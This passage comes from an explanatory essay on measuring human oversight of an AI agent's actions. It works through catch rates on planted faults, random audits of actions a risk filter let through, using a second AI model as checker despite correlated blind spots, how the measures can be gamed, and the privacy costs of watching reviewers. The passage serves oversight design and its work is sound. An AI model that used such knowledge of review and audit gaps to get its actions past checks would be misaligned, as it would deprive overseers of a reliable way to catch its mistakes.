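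| Time | Typical review time against the time available, and length of the queue | There are more cases than anyone can read |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | Reviewers decide without the evidence |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions where reviewers record their own view first, and how often they disagree with the AI | Reviewers adopt the machine's answer |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted faults over time, and override rate against the machine's error rate | Review has become routine approval |
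| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Reviewers have a reason to approve |
| Power to halt | Time taken to stop the system in drills | The stop button fails or works too late |

Some of these measures are much stronger evidence than others. A drill shows directly whether people can stop the system. A decision record can be complete without anyone having read it, and an organisation chart can't show whether a reviewer feels free to object. The list also has no direct measure of false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected nearly everything would score well on planted faults. Only the comparison of overrides with errors might reveal this problem.

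Ghanem adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, but this holds only over enough cases. If 2% of actions are bad, a reviewer who handles 50 a day will see no bad ones on about 36% of days and should override nothing on those days.

Ghanem's article reports no new experiment, and the running example casts doubt on its untested prediction that, when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more mistakes than approving each one. A reviewer who thoroughly checks a random 40 of the 1,000 actions finds 0.8 bad ones a day. One who clicks through all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of the bad ones, like Anthropic's testers, stops 2.7. Random checking catches more only if the catch rate for approvals falls below 4%, so to do better than a reviewer like that, the sample would have to favour risky actions. In Ghanem's scheme, though, actions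 run without approval mainly when people can easily undo them or check them independently, so finding a mistake later may often be enough.

### Four measures for the 1,000 actions

An organisation could use four measures in the example. Suppose a risk score sends 60 of the day's 1,000 actions to the reviewer and lets the other 940 go ahead. Of the 60 sent for review, 16 are bad.

1. **Where the time goes.** The log of review times, combined with the risk labels, gives the lift. This costs almost nothing once the log exists.
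2. **Catch rate.** One planted error a day takes about three minutes of the reviewer's time and gives about 20 results a month.
3. **False alarms.** A second person rechecks a few of the reviewer's rejections. Five a day would take 15 minutes.
4. **A random audit of unreviewed actions.** Someone examines a sample of the 940, which is the only one of the four that can reveal what the risk score missed.

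The list leaves out approval rates and confidence ratings, which are poor guides to how well someone reviews. The four measures don't cover judgment calls, so an organisation could also record people's own views on a few important choices before they see the AI's.

### Auditing what nobody reviewed

In the example, 4 of the 940 unreviewed actions are bad. The chance that a random 50 include none of them is

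(890/940) × (889/939) × (888/938) × (887/937) ≈ 0.80

so one day's audit finds at least one bad action about 20% of the time. If the auditor takes a new sample every day for two weeks, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.80¹⁴, or about 95%. With ten working days instead of 14, it is about 89%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action. An auditor who notices only half of them has about a 78% chance of finding at least one in 14 days.

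Finding one bad action shows that the filter misses some, but not how many. After 14 days the auditor has checked 700 actions and should have found about three bad ones. Wilson's formula then gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 12 missed bad actions a day, so the filter could be catching over 90% of the bad actions or fewer than 60%. Even if the auditor finds none in two weeks, the filter could be missing as many as 4 a day.

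Auditing fifty actions a day at three minutes each takes two and a half hours, more than the two hours the organisation spends on review, and costs $100 at $40 an hour. The auditor would find about one bad action every five days. At a loss of $5,000 each, the audit pays for itself if early discovery saves a tenth of the loss. If the damage is permanent, the audit is worth paying for only if it leads to a better filter. Auditing ten actions a day would take half an hour, but reaching the same 95% would take about 70 days.

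The obvious way to save time is to have another AI model do the audit. The risk is that it will overlook the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem proposes a ratio to test for this:

share of the agent's own mistakes that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted mistakes that it misses

A ratio of 1 suggests that the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the agent's. If the checker misses 10% of the planted mistakes but 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and a test using only planted mistakes would make the checker look far better than it is. Using several models helps only partly. Ghanem cites a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. An organisation would therefore still need people to audit some cases, if only to find the agent's own mistakes and measure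 what share of them the checker misses.

The auditor should draw the sample from the tools' own records, so that it includes any actions that bypassed the filter. The sample should include some whole tasks, to catch harm that builds up over several steps.

The audit and the catch rate together can show what to fix first. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the 16 bad actions in the queue each day, about 14 get past the reviewer and 4 get past the filter. Two weeks of data would probably be enough to show that review is the bigger problem. If the reviewer catches 60%, about 6 get past the reviewer and 4 get past the filter, and it would take several months to tell which number is larger.

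### When a measure becomes a target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded or punished based on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it could affect all the measures here.

Suppose a manager sets a minimum of three minutes per review. Sixty reviews would then take three hours, but the reviewer has only two. The easiest way to comply is to open several cases at once and do something else while the clocks run. The log would record at least three minutes for each of the 60 reviews, and the organisation would lose its evidence of hurried approval.

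Override quotas have a similar problem, and regulators may be encouraging them by accident. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If an employer in the running example required the reviewer to reject 5% of the 1,000 proposals, even a perfect reviewer would have to block 30 good actions along with the 20 bad ones. A less able reviewer would probably fill the quota with whatever is easiest to reject, such as harmless, unimportant actions.

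The four measures can go wrong as well:

- **Lift** rises if the system escalates only the few actions it is surest about, while the other bad ones go ahead unseen.
- **The catch rate** rises if reviewers reject anything odd, if they warn each other about the test, or if a manager plants only obvious errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly.
- **False alarms** fall if reviewers stop objecting.
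- **The audit** finds less if the auditor answers to whoever built the filter, or defines "bad" more narrowly.

It helps to report these measures together, because some ways of inflating one make another worse. A reviewer who rejects more work can improve the catch rate, but will also raise more false alarms. An organisation can raise its lift by escalating less, but auditors will then find more missed actions. Reporting the measures together doesn't protect against leaked tests or a compliant auditor, so someone outside the team should choose the planted errors and draw the samples.

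### The cost of watching the reviewers

These measures involve monitoring people at work, which can harm the oversight it is supposed to improve. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive but may also put them under stress. If they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let a bad output through because they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. A badly designed job can also lead people to override good outputs in order to feel needed.

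The four measures need much less surveillance than cameras or keystroke records. The audit examines the agent's work and doesn't involve watching the reviewer. An employer can report catch rates and false alarms for a whole team, since one person's scores would be too uncertain to decide their pay, but a team's average can hide one member who approves everything.

The log of review times is the most sensitive of the four, because a manager can easily use it to rank people by speed. Cigna's monthly scorecards did roughly this. An employer that needs the log only to calculate lift could remove the names and delete the raw records after a few weeks, unless the law requires it to keep them.

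More intrusive methods could also create legal problems in the EU. The AI Act already bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, so a webcam tool that scored reviewers for boredom might be illegal. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so from December 2027 an employer that used a model to grade reviewers' diligence would have to tell them beforehand and assign a competent person to oversee the grading.
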